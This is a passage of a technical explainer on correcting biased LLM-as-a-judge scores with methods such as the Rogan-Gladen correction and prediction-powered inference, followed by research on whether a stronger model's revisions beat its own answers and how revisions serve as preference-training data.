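The sensitivity is 61.2/72.0, or 85%, and the specificity is 27.1/28.0, or 97%. The grader almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects about one correct answer in seven, so its score is 10 points too low. The correct answers it rejected often contained details missing from a short official reply, which the grader treated as complete.

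*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes graders with the opposite fault. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs, and each model then graded the feedback from all 14. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

With a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, J is only 0.21, and a true gap of 20 points between two models shrinks to about 4. A model whose feedback is valid 90% of the time would score 93.9%, and one at 70% would score 89.7%. The strict legal grader would show the same gap as about 16 points. Its score for the better model would be further from the true value than the lenient grader's, but it would be far better at telling the two models apart.

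This difference doesn't show up in the agreement rate. The legal grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, and the lenient grader would agree with them on 88.9% of outputs from a model that is right 90% of the time.

Majority voting did little to correct the graders' leniency, since most of them made the same kind of mistake. AICET reports that it cut the largest error in any model's score from 17.6 points to 14.8. Rejecting feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 graders objected cut that error to 2.8 points. The most accurate approach estimated each grader's sensitivity and specificity from five sets of human-labelled feedback and corrected for them, which cut the largest error to 1.2 points. The labelling took about 200 person-hours.

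### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for the raw score gives the true score:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model graders, using human-labelled outputs to estimate the sensitivity and specificity. For the raw score of 60% above, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 50%, which is the true score.

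The correction can change the size of a reported improvement. In the fire-safety study, GPT-4o's graded score was 44.0% when a search tool supplied the legal texts and 59.0% when GPT-4o received exactly the right ones. If the grader's error rates were the same in both settings, the corrected scores are about 50% and 68%, and the gap grows from 15 points to 18.

A corrected score needs a wider confidence interval, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If the grader scores N outputs and people label n_good good outputs and n_bad bad ones, the variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately:

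[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n_bad + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n_good] / J²

Only the first term shrinks as the grader scores more outputs. Dividing by J² also magnifies the chance error from every source. The standard error is multiplied by 1.7 when J is 0.6, and by almost 5 for the lenient grader, whose J is 0.21.

Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 graded outputs and 200 human labels. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true scores between 0 and 100%. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few values where the grader's errors nearly cancelled out. The interval corrected using the human labels contained it about 95% of the time at every value. The method also removed most of the bias from real win rates on Chatbot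 Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, but the intervals for six models were 18 to 27 points wide.

For scales with more than two grades, the correction uses a full table of error rates instead of sensitivity and specificity. In a simulation with six grades for conference papers, the raw scores put 312 of 1,000 papers in "weak accept", when only 250 belonged there. The correction reduced the count to about 265. Each extra grade adds error rates to estimate, and a random sample is likely to supply too few labels for rare grades.

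### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's average error without estimating sensitivity and specificity, so it works for numerical scores as well as for good-or-bad labels. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The basic version has four steps:

1. Draw n outputs at random, and obtain both a human label and a grader score for each.
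2. Have the grader score N other outputs from the same test, and take the average.
3. On the n labelled outputs, subtract the grader's average from the human average. This estimates the correction that the grader needs.
4. Add the correction to the average from step 2.

Suppose people call 100 of 200 labelled outputs good, and the grader from the example calls 120 of the same 200 good. The correction is 50% − 60%, or −10 percentage points. If the grader also calls 60% of the other 1,000 outputs good, the corrected estimate is 50%.

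The variance of this estimate is Var(g)/N + Var(h − g)/n, where g is the grader's score for an output and h is the human label. If the grader errs often, h − g varies a lot, and the estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. A tuned version avoids this problem with a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (grader average on the N outputs − grader average on the n labelled outputs)

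A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives the basic version. The bracket measures whether the labelled sample was lucky or unlucky. If the grader scores the labelled outputs lower than the rest, they were probably a weak batch by chance, so the estimate moves up from the human average. The more closely the grader's scores follow the human labels, the further it should move. The weight with the lowest variance is:

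λ = Cov(h, g) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(g)]

Here Cov(h, g) is the covariance, which measures how much the two scores vary together. In practice, researchers estimate λ from the same labels, which can introduce a slight bias when there are few labels.

With the best weight, the precision matches what a larger number of human labels would give on their own. This effective number of human labels is:

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

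where ρ is the correlation between human labels and grader scores across outputs. If the grader scores an unlimited number of outputs, the formula becomes n/(1 − ρ²), and no further grading can raise it. For the strict legal grader ρ² is 0.57, so 100 human labels could be worth up to 234. For the lenient grader and a model that is right 90% of the time, ρ² is 0.07, and 100 labels are worth at most 107. The two graders have practically the same agreement rate.

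### The methods on the same data

The table compares the methods on one set of data, with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 human labels that happen to split evenly between good and bad. The raw score is 0.6, the sensitivity is 0.9, and the specificity is 0.7.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Effective human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw grader score | 60% | ±3.0 points | (biased) |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 50% | ±10.3 points | 91 |
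| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points | 200 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6.8 points | 210 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±5.7 points | 291 |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but its interval is the only one that misses the true score. The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. It does not use the fact that half of the labelled outputs were good, which is direct evidence about the true score.

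The Rogan-Gladen estimate is also highly sensitive to chance. If the grader had happened to accept 63% of the 1,000 outputs instead of 60%, the estimate would have risen by 5 points, to 55%. The tuned estimate, with a weight of 0.52, would have risen by only 1.6 points.

For a model that is right 90% of the time, 200 random human labels alone give a margin of error of about 4 points. Adding 1,000 grades from the lenient grader and applying the Rogan-Gladen correction would widen the margin to roughly 17 points.

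Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples even basic prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. They also studied a maximum-likelihood method, which finds the true score, sensitivity and specificity that best fit all the data at once. It is as precise as tuned prediction-powered inference. Modelling the grader's error rates is therefore fine, as long as the method also uses the proportion of outputs that humans labelled good.

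Better graders can make the Rogan-Gladen correction worthwhile. Lee and colleagues calculate when it beats human labels alone, assuming the grader can label unlimited outputs. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the outputs are good. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker graders. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier to grade.

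### When the labelled outputs differ from the test

Estimating the score from human labels alone or with prediction-powered inference requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the test. Researchers often lack such a sample, for example because they collected the labels months earlier or deliberately included many bad outputs to see which mistakes the grader misses. If they chose 100 good and 100 bad outputs, the human average would be 50% whatever the true score was.

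The Rogan-Gladen correction still works here. Suppose the same 200 labels come from an old set, and 70% of the new test outputs are good. The grader's raw score is 72%, and the correction gives (0.72 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 70%. Basic prediction-powered inference gives 62%, because it subtracts the 10-point bias measured on the old set, while the grader's bias on the new outputs is only 2 points. The tuned version gives about 56%, since it stays closer to the old human average of 50%. Of the five estimates Lee and colleagues compared in simulations with shifts of this kind, only the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed unbiased.

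This protection depends on the grader having the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. The proportion of good outputs can differ between the sets, but the old error rates may no longer apply if the bad outputs are of a different kind, for example if they are longer or contain subtler mistakes. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long answers, which takes more labels.

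For a new test, labeling a fresh random sample and using tuned prediction-powered inference is usually safer. The Rogan-Gladen correction is suitable when fresh labels are unavailable and the outputs are the same kind as before, such as when monitoring one system as its success rate changes.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much any correction of this kind can gain. They assume that:

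- the human labels and the grader's verdicts are both either good or bad;
- people label a random sample of the outputs;
- the correction is unbiased, and uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the prompts;
- the grader agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

The last assumption is meant to describe an older model evaluating a new one. In a classification task with two options, the agreement rate is the grader's accuracy, so the assumption means the grader is no more accurate than the evaluated model. Under these conditions, the grader can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many outputs it scores.

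Dorner and colleagues begin their proof by using the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased correction beats tuned prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The gain therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), and the remaining step is to show that ρ² is at most one half.

An example shows where the one half comes from. Suppose the evaluated model succeeds on 90 of 100 outputs, and the grader agrees with people on 90. The correlation is highest if the grader catches all 10 bad outputs and makes its 10 mistakes on good ones. It then rejects 20 outputs, and half of those rejections are wrong. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, which makes the human labels as useful as 1.8 times as many labels without the grader. If both accuracies were 99%, the multiplier would be 1.98. A strong model makes so few mistakes that even an accurate grader rejects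 as many good outputs as bad ones.

The limit is higher when the grader is better than the evaluated model. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the human labels can be worth up to four times as many labels, and if it makes a fifth as many, up to ten times. For example, the tenfold limit would apply to a grader that agrees with people on 96% of outputs and tests a model that succeeds on 80%, because their error rates are 4% and 20%.

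Judging an answer can also be easier than producing one. GPT-4o answered 72% of the fire-safety questions correctly, but when it graded answers using the official reply, it agreed with people 88% of the time. That is why its grades could make the human labels in that study as useful as 2.3 times as many labels, even though it was grading its own answers.

**Results on MMLU and MT-Bench.** Dorner and colleagues used measured correlations to calculate the highest possible gain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they graded one model's answers using another's as the answer key. The maximum gain was below two, and often far below, except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's verdicts with the majority view of human experts for six models. The maximum gain came close to two for some models but never reached it.

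They also looked for ways around the limit. In one test, they replaced the grader's yes-or-no verdict with the probability it gave to the evaluated model's answer. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, this always increased the gain. The gain rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the grader, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the grader. In another test, they treated the 57 subjects of MMLU separately, since a grader that was weaker overall might be stronger in some of them. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models, no subject had a gain above two.

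The limit depends on how accurate the grader is relative to the model it evaluates, so it applies equally to new models and to the old ones in these experiments. It matters most when testing the strongest models on tasks without reference answers or rubrics.

### Agreement and rankings

A high agreement rate is also weak evidence that the grader ranks models correctly. At 85% agreement, a model's score can be off by 15 points if all the grader's mistakes go in the same direction, and the grader can overrate one model while underrating another.

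Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of outputs and model B on 55%, and the grader agrees with people 85% of the time on each model. If its only mistakes on A are rejecting good outputs, A scores 65%. If its only mistakes on B are accepting bad outputs, B scores 70%. The grader then ranks B above A, although B's success rate is 25 points lower.

Under Dorner and colleagues' general rule, a grader that agrees with people at a rate of r is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if the true gap between them is larger than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, the gap must exceed 30 points. To guarantee the order of two models that are 2 points apart, the grader would have to agree with people more than 99% of the time on both models' outputs.

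This is a worst case, and real graders seldom treat two models so differently. In another experiment by Dorner and colleagues, a simulated grader that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random ranked models on MMLU almost perfectly. An inaccurate grader can still rank models well if its error rates are similar for all of them.

A grader that answers most questions correctly can still rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4 answered 84% of the MMLU questions correctly, and Llama 3 70B answered 79%. When Llama graded the ten leading models, their order changed substantially. In the worst case, every evaluated model correctly answers every question that the grader does, plus some that the grader gets wrong. On questions with two options, the grader then marks a model down for each extra correct answer, which exactly reverses the ranking.

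### Reusing labels across models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a grader's sensitivity and specificity once, then reusing them to correct the scores of other models, can make a comparison worse than leaving the scores uncorrected. Measuring them separately for each model requires labelling outputs from every model, which is expensive.

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on model A, which succeeds 50% of the time. Model B succeeds 54% of the time, but its mistakes are easier to spot, so the grader's specificity on its outputs is 0.8. The raw scores are 60% for A and 57.8% for B, which puts them in the wrong order. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 50% and 46.3%, so B now appears to trail by 3.7 points instead of 2.2. The correction divides the effect of any mismatch in error rates by J (sensitivity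 plus specificity minus 1, here 0.6), so the same mismatch would cause a larger error with a less informative grader.

Fiedler measured how much J varies between models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU:

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3 12B | J on Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
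| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In biology, both graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. The interval for Mistral Large's J on Gemma includes zero, so its verdicts on those answers may have carried no information. Using the same error rates for Qwen and Gemma led to a confident but wrong conclusion that the worse model was better.

Simulations gave a similar result. When two models were 5 points apart and J was 0.3 on one of them, the shared correction became more biased than the raw scores once the two J values differed by 0.3. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model stayed reliable.

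Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with confidence intervals, before trusting a shared correction. Sharing can be unsafe even when the confidence interval for the difference in J includes zero, because small samples can hide a sizeable difference. In mathematics, for example, Mistral Large's J differed by 0.12 between the models, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.02. Checking J requires human labels for each model, so sharing saves money only in later evaluations of the same models with the same grader.

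### Bounds on the grader's error rates

Much of the uncertainty in a corrected score comes from not knowing the grader's error rates. In the example with 200 human labels, if the sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the 1,000 grades would add the equivalent of 375 labels to those 200. This would raise the effective number of labels from 291 to 575 and reduce the margin from 5.7 points to about 4.1. The gain from further grading would also have no upper limit.

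However, scoring more outputs doesn't correct the error caused by assuming a wrong sensitivity or specificity. If researchers assumed a sensitivity of 0.95 when it was really 0.9, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would settle at 46% instead of 50%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the human labels to calculate a plausible range for each error rate, then find the true score that best fits all the data while keeping both rates within their ranges. This method introduces a small bias to reduce variance. The factor-of-two theorem covers only unbiased corrections, so it doesn't apply here.

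The mean squared error, a measure of accuracy that combines bias and variance, fell by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned prediction-powered inference, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. When the outputs were also split into groups by the grader's confidence and each group was fitted separately, the error fell by up to about 30%, equivalent to about 40% more labels.

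The gains were largest when labels were scarce. This fits the theory, in which the variance advantage shrinks as data accumulates while any bias from wrong bounds remains. But the theory covers only error rates fixed in advance. The evidence for ranges estimated from the same labels comes from experiments, mostly on small models such as Alpaca-7B.

### Length bias in pairwise grading

Some researchers try to correct pairwise graders without human labels. They fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a quality score and predicts the winner from the difference between two scores. To account for a preference for long answers, they add a term for length and then treat the quality scores as free of length bias.

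Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the grader's comparisons can't separate quality from length bias. If long answers keep winning, they may be better, or the grader may favor length. Raising the quality scores of all long answers and lowering the length term by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every possible split between quality and length bias fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. The split comes entirely from an assumption in the statistical model, usually that length and quality are unrelated.

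Position bias doesn't have this problem, because the evaluator can show the same two answers in both orders. Xu and colleagues do something similar for length by writing the same content in a short and a long version. Since the two versions are equal in quality by design, any difference in the verdicts reveals length bias.

Another solution is to collect at least 10 trusted labels and use the correction only if it improves agreement with them. In 6,000 trials, this check never approved a correction it should have rejected, though Xu and colleagues say the true rate of such errors could be as high as 6%.

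The correction can help cheap graders. Xu and colleagues asked 15 graders to find the five best of 30 answers. Llama 3.1 8B found half of them without the correction and 82% with it, and four other inexpensive graders improved by at least 20 points. The leading models gained nothing, because they showed no length bias. The correction's main assumption is that length is independent of quality, and the researchers had made this true of these answers. On two existing datasets, SummEval and Nectar, the correction made the results worse.

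## Does a reviser add anything beyond its own ability?

A stronger model usually improves a weaker model's answer, but the revised answer is seldom better than one the stronger model writes from scratch. Across 48 pairs of open models, revised answers were about three points less accurate on average than the stronger model's own, and drafting and revising together cost 2.8 times as much as one call to the stronger model. Revised answers are less accurate mainly because revisers tend to keep mistakes from the drafts. Revisions may work better as training data, where staying close to the draft can be an advantage.

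### Two baselines

Researchers usually report how much a revision improves on the original model, the one that wrote the draft. If both models are available, though, the obvious alternative is to give the question to the better one and skip the revision. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, therefore measure two gains:

gain over the original model = revised accuracy − original model's accuracy

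gain over the stronger model = revised accuracy − stronger model's accuracy

The capability gap is the difference in accuracy between the two models when each works alone. When the stronger model does the revising, the definitions give:

gain over the original model = capability gap + gain over the stronger model

In one of their tests, Qwen3-8B revised Llama-3.1-8B's answers to mathematics problems, which raised accuracy by 33.2 points, from about 41% to 74%. But Qwen alone scored about 81%, which was 39.6 points above Llama and 6.4 points above the revised answers. Without Qwen's own score for comparison, revision would look like a great success.

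Zhang and Shrestha use "capability transfer" for the part of the gain that comes from the difference in ability between the two models, since the reviser could have supplied those answers without a draft. They count revision as adding something only if it beats the stronger model alone. When the weaker model revises, the original model is the stronger one, so the gain over the original model is the same as the gain over the stronger model.

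### Results for 48 pairs of models

Zhang and Shrestha tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They formed 48 pairs, with capability gaps from 0.5 to 39.6 points, and had each model in a pair revise the other's answers, for a total of 96 tests. The questions covered mathematics (2,500), general knowledge (2,500), programming (832) and reasoning (901). Programs graded all the answers, so grader bias did not affect the results. The prompt told the reviser that the proposed solution might be right or wrong, and asked it to keep a correct solution and fix an incorrect one.

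| | Stronger model revises | Weaker model revises |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 48 | 48 |
| Average gain over the original model | +7.6 points | −1.6 points |
| Average gain over the stronger model | −3.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Tests that beat the stronger model alone | 1 | 8 |
| Cost relative to the stronger model alone | 2.8 times | 2.6 times |

In 9 of the 96 tests, revision beat the stronger model by a margin whose 95% interval lies entirely above zero. Two or three tests would meet that criterion by chance if revision made no difference. All nine tests were in mathematics or general knowledge. Weaker revisers did worst in programming, where they lowered accuracy by 4 points on average.

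A wider capability gap made the result worse. When the reviser was the stronger model, each extra 10 points of gap was associated with a revised score another 1.8 points below what the reviser scored alone. Seven of the nine successes came from a weaker model revising one that was at most 7 points better. But of the 26 tests in which a weaker model revised one less than 8 points ahead, 7 beat the stronger model and 7 did significantly worse. These two groups differed mostly in how often the reviser preserved correct answers. On questions that only the original model could solve, the successful revisers left the answer correct 92% of the time, and the harmful ones 72%.

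Compute here is each model's size multiplied by the number of tokens it reads and writes. A revision needs two calls, and the reviser must read the whole draft, which is typically longer than everything it would read and write when answering alone. So even when the draft already exists, asking the stronger model to start again takes less compute than asking it to revise.

### Anchoring on the draft

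One problem in the mathematics set is to find how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These numbers are the squares of primes, and 31² is 961, so the answer is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. Llama-3.1-8B leaves out 31 and answers 10. Qwen3-8B gets 11 on its own. When it revises Llama's solution, it correctly writes that the primes can go up to 31, then copies Llama's list, which stops at 29, and answers 10.

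Reading the original model's answer pulls the reviser's own answer towards it, an effect called anchoring. On questions that the reviser could solve alone but the original model could not, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the stronger model revised and 17% when the weaker one did. When the final answer to these questions was wrong, it matched the original model's wrong answer more than half the time.

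The draft helps on some questions. The next table compares the revised answers with what the stronger model achieved alone, averaged over the 48 tests in which it was the reviser.

| Who solves the question alone | Effect of revision | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original model | Keeps the right answer | +5.8 points |
| Neither model | Finds the right answer | +2.9 points |
| Only the reviser | Loses the right answer | −9.8 points |
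| Both models | Loses the right answer | −1.9 points |

The changes add up to −3.0 points, which matches the reported −3.1 apart from rounding. Revisers therefore gained nearly 9 points on questions they would have missed alone and lost nearly 12 on questions they would have solved alone.

Revisers drop right answers mostly because they read another model's mistake, rather than because they make a second pass. Zhang and Shrestha tested this by showing revisers their own answers instead of the other model's. In mathematics, revisers kept 467 of the 468 right answers that only they had found when they reread their own answers, and 306 when they read the other model's wrong answers. In general knowledge, they kept 449 and 218 out of 493.

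The instruction to keep correct solutions might also encourage anchoring, so Zhang and Shrestha tried a prompt that dropped it and told the reviser to solve the problem and state its answer before considering the draft. This prompt did no better. Revisers kept 55% of the right answers that only they had, compared with 61% under the ordinary prompt. They almost never abandoned a right answer once they had stated it. The losses came before that point, because the draft was already in the input while the reviser was working out its own answer. Getting a truly independent answer requires a separate call that leaves out the draft.

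Models can anchor on their own failed work too. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code models make local edits when they see their failed program, but rethink the problem when asked again without it. This anchoring was about equally strong at every size tested, up to 7 billion parameters, but it did less harm in the larger models, whose failed programs were better starting points.

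### Picking an answer instead of revising one

In the average pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on 7.5% of all the questions. Zhang and Shrestha tried to recover some of these correct answers with a selector, a small classifier that picks between the two models' separate answers. It uses signals such as the answers' length, the probabilities the models gave to their own words, and whether the answers agree.

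The selector was only 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone, at 1.9 times the cost, but it beat revision by 4.2 points when the stronger model revised and by 2.7 points when the weaker one did. It was not significantly worse than revision in any of the 48 pairs, whichever model revised. It was also cheaper than revision in every pair, although the saving nearly disappears if writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, which is closer to how providers charge.

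A commercial grader called JEV did even better. It read both answers, estimated which was right, and scored 4.1 points higher than the stronger model for a fee of at most $0.21 per 1,000 questions. On these tasks, using a second model call to grade answers helped more than using it to rewrite them.

A practical drawback of the selector is that it needs questions with known answers. For mathematics and general knowledge, the researchers trained it on 1,000 such questions for each pair. A simple rule that needs no labels, picking the answer whose words the models assigned higher probability, did 3.7 points worse than using the stronger model alone. Zhang and Shrestha reply that knowing which model is stronger takes labelled questions anyway. That is true, but far fewer than 1,000 are usually enough when one model is clearly better.

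A stronger reviser does better when it sees its own earlier answer alongside the draft, but this takes a third call. On mathematics and knowledge questions that exactly one of the two models could solve, the stronger model was right 73% of the time alone, 56% when it revised the draft, and 74% to 75% when it also saw its own answer. The selector was right 79% of the time. Weaker revisers did worse with both answers than with the draft alone, because they often went back to their own mistakes.

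### Stronger models and extended reasoning

Most of these tests used small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the models could not work through a problem at length before answering. Zhang and Shrestha switched it on for Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, which raised the model's score when working alone from 83% to 96%. When Qwen revised Llama's answers, it got 93% of the problems that only Qwen had solved alone right, up from 77%. The revised answers were still 2.8 percentage points less accurate overall than Qwen's own.

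Qwen3-8B also revised answers that the larger Qwen3-32B had written without extended reasoning, and scored 3.0 points lower than it did working alone. The smaller model was the more accurate of the two in this setup, but when revising it got 21 of the 64 questions that only it had solved wrong, and in 14 of those it adopted the larger model's wrong answer. Some of the other losses may be random, because the answers were sampled and a model can miss a question it solved before. When all the models used extended reasoning, each solved at least 96% of the problems alone, which left too little room to measure any effect of revision.

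*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. Newer models have since overtaken both. The reviser could read the draft but not run it.

| Who wrote the draft | No revision | Claude revises | GPT-5.5 revises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Claude's revisions raised GPT-5.5's score by 18.1 points, but Claude alone scored 19.8 points higher than GPT-5.5. The 1.7-point difference amounts to two problems out of 116, too few to show that revision did any harm. Revision cost about twice as much as using Claude alone, at $0.44 per problem compared with $0.23.

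GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by revising its own drafts, so much of the improvement did not require a stronger model. Some fixes were trivial, such as one in which Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the program.

When GPT-5.5 revised Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 failing programs and broke 13 working ones. Xiang and colleagues read some of these cases and found that the harmful revisions tended to replace a sound program with a new design, while the helpful ones repaired a single flaw. A weak reviser can therefore do damage by replacing a good draft, as well as by anchoring on a bad one.

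*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) reports an apparent exception. It tested two pairs of commercial models. In pair A, GPT-5-mini revised drafts by Gemini Flash Lite, and in pair B, Gemini Flash revised drafts by the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. As a control, the reviser was also given an empty draft, a placeholder in the right format with no real content.

| Questions | Pair | Original model alone | Reviser alone | Real draft revised | Empty draft revised |
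|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | A | 61.6% | 76.3% | 79.3% | 74.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | B | 33.3% | 89.9% | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | A | 12.6% | 17.5% | 20.2% | 18.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | B | 11.3% | 41.7% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | A | 50.6% | 61.1% | 83.9% | 87.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | B | 28.5% | 43.1% | 78.1% | 86.0% |

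In programming, revision beat the stronger model alone by 23 and 35 points. Revising an empty draft worked even better, so the gain must come from the revision prompt. Compared with the empty draft, the real drafts lowered accuracy by 3 points in pair A and 8 in pair B. Ning and colleagues suggest that a placeholder shaped like code leads the model to return a complete program with proper input and output handling. Whatever the cause, the stronger model could do better than it did with the direct prompt. A fair baseline gives it a good prompt as well as the same questions.

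On the other two benchmarks, revision did slightly better than the stronger model in pair A and worse in pair B, where the capability gap was much wider. Neither pattern is very firm. Across the two benchmarks combined, revision in pair A gained 51 questions and lost 33 relative to the stronger model, which could be chance. In pair B it gained 38 and lost 62, which is less likely to be chance.

### Revising prose

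There is little evidence on open-ended writing, partly because no program can mark it. Studies also tend to leave out the second baseline. *CraftAlign* (2026), which develops guidance for revising AI-written stories, includes a careful human test. Readers see five stories written for the same prompt (one by a person, the original AI story, and three revisions by Gemini 3 Flash) and pick the two that seem most human. This can show whether the revisions improve on the original, but not whether Gemini would have written a better story from scratch, because the test doesn't include one.

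Good drafts may also be easier to make worse. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examines how people and language models edit scientific abstracts. In one comparison, editing raised the average coherence score of the weaker half of abstracts from 25 to 36, but lowered that of the stronger half from 74 to 60. Part of this is probably regression to the mean. If the scores are noisy, abstracts that happened to score high the first time will tend to score lower the next time, even if nobody edits them. This can't be the full explanation, since the stronger half's score for economy of wording rose from 74 to 79.

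For some writing, the stronger model can't replace the author. It can't write the abstract of a study whose results it has never seen, and an author may want to keep their own voice. In such cases the draft contains information that the reviser lacks, and the revision should be compared with the original draft. The reviser could write a story or an essay from a short prompt by itself, so there the revision should be compared with what the reviser writes alone. People should judge that comparison, because a model that scores its own revisions may favour them.

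### Revisions as training data

Developers who train a weaker model on revisions want it to gain capability from the stronger model. The relevant comparison is between training on revisions and training on answers that the stronger model wrote from scratch.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison using preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In its method, contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), the rejected answer comes from the model being trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the preferred answer is a light revision of it by GPT-4-turbo. In one example, Llama counts two of the five restaurants in a table as being in Paris, and the revision corrects the number to three while keeping the outline of the answer.

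For comparison, the researchers built a second dataset from the same 32,000 prompts, with preferred answers that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch. They trained Llama on each dataset in several ways and measured the change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the average change over 18 checkpoints saved during training.

| Preferred answers | Training method | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
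|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | Contrast with the rejected answer | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Written from scratch | Contrast with the rejected answer | −2.7 points | −12.0 points |
| Revisions | Imitation of the preferred answer only | −0.9 points | +0.9 points |
| Written from scratch | Imitation of the preferred answer only | +0.5 points | +2.7 points |

Revisions were much better for contrastive training, while answers written from scratch were somewhat better for plain imitation. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the first result to how much the two answers in each pair have in common. Contrastive training pushes the model towards anything that distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one. Two answers written independently differ in many ways, such as length, layout and tone, and most of those differences have nothing to do with quality. A light revision differs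 from the original mainly where it fixes something, so the model learns from those fixes.

This explains how revision can produce useful training data even when it is a poor way to get correct answers. Staying close to the draft makes a delivered answer less accurate, but it also reduces irrelevant differences between the two answers in a training pair. The revised answer also doesn't have to be as good as the reviser's best work, because the model learns from the difference between the two answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) supports this second point. Pairs in which a small, weak model wrote the preferred answers trained a larger model about as well as an established dataset did.

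The CLAIR result is less decisive than its headline figure suggests. The reported gain of 7.65 points, which closes 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo, comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen using the same benchmark that measured the gain. The average checkpoint gained 2.9 points, or about 17% of the gap. The experiment also trained only one model. On AlpacaEval, where a language model grades chat answers, imitating GPT-4-turbo's own answers gained 7.0 points, while contrastive training on revisions gained 5.1.

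The training method also matters. The contrastive method in the table directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. The more common direct preference optimization (DPO) only widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities, and training on revisions with it lowered the average score on the June version by 1.7 points. A likely cause, described in the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) on a language model of that name, is that DPO can make both answers less probable as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. This happens most when the two are nearly identical. Revisions can also be too light. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* found that the gain from training grew with the difference in quality between the two answers, then levelled off. The ideal revision would therefore change few words but improve the answer a lot.

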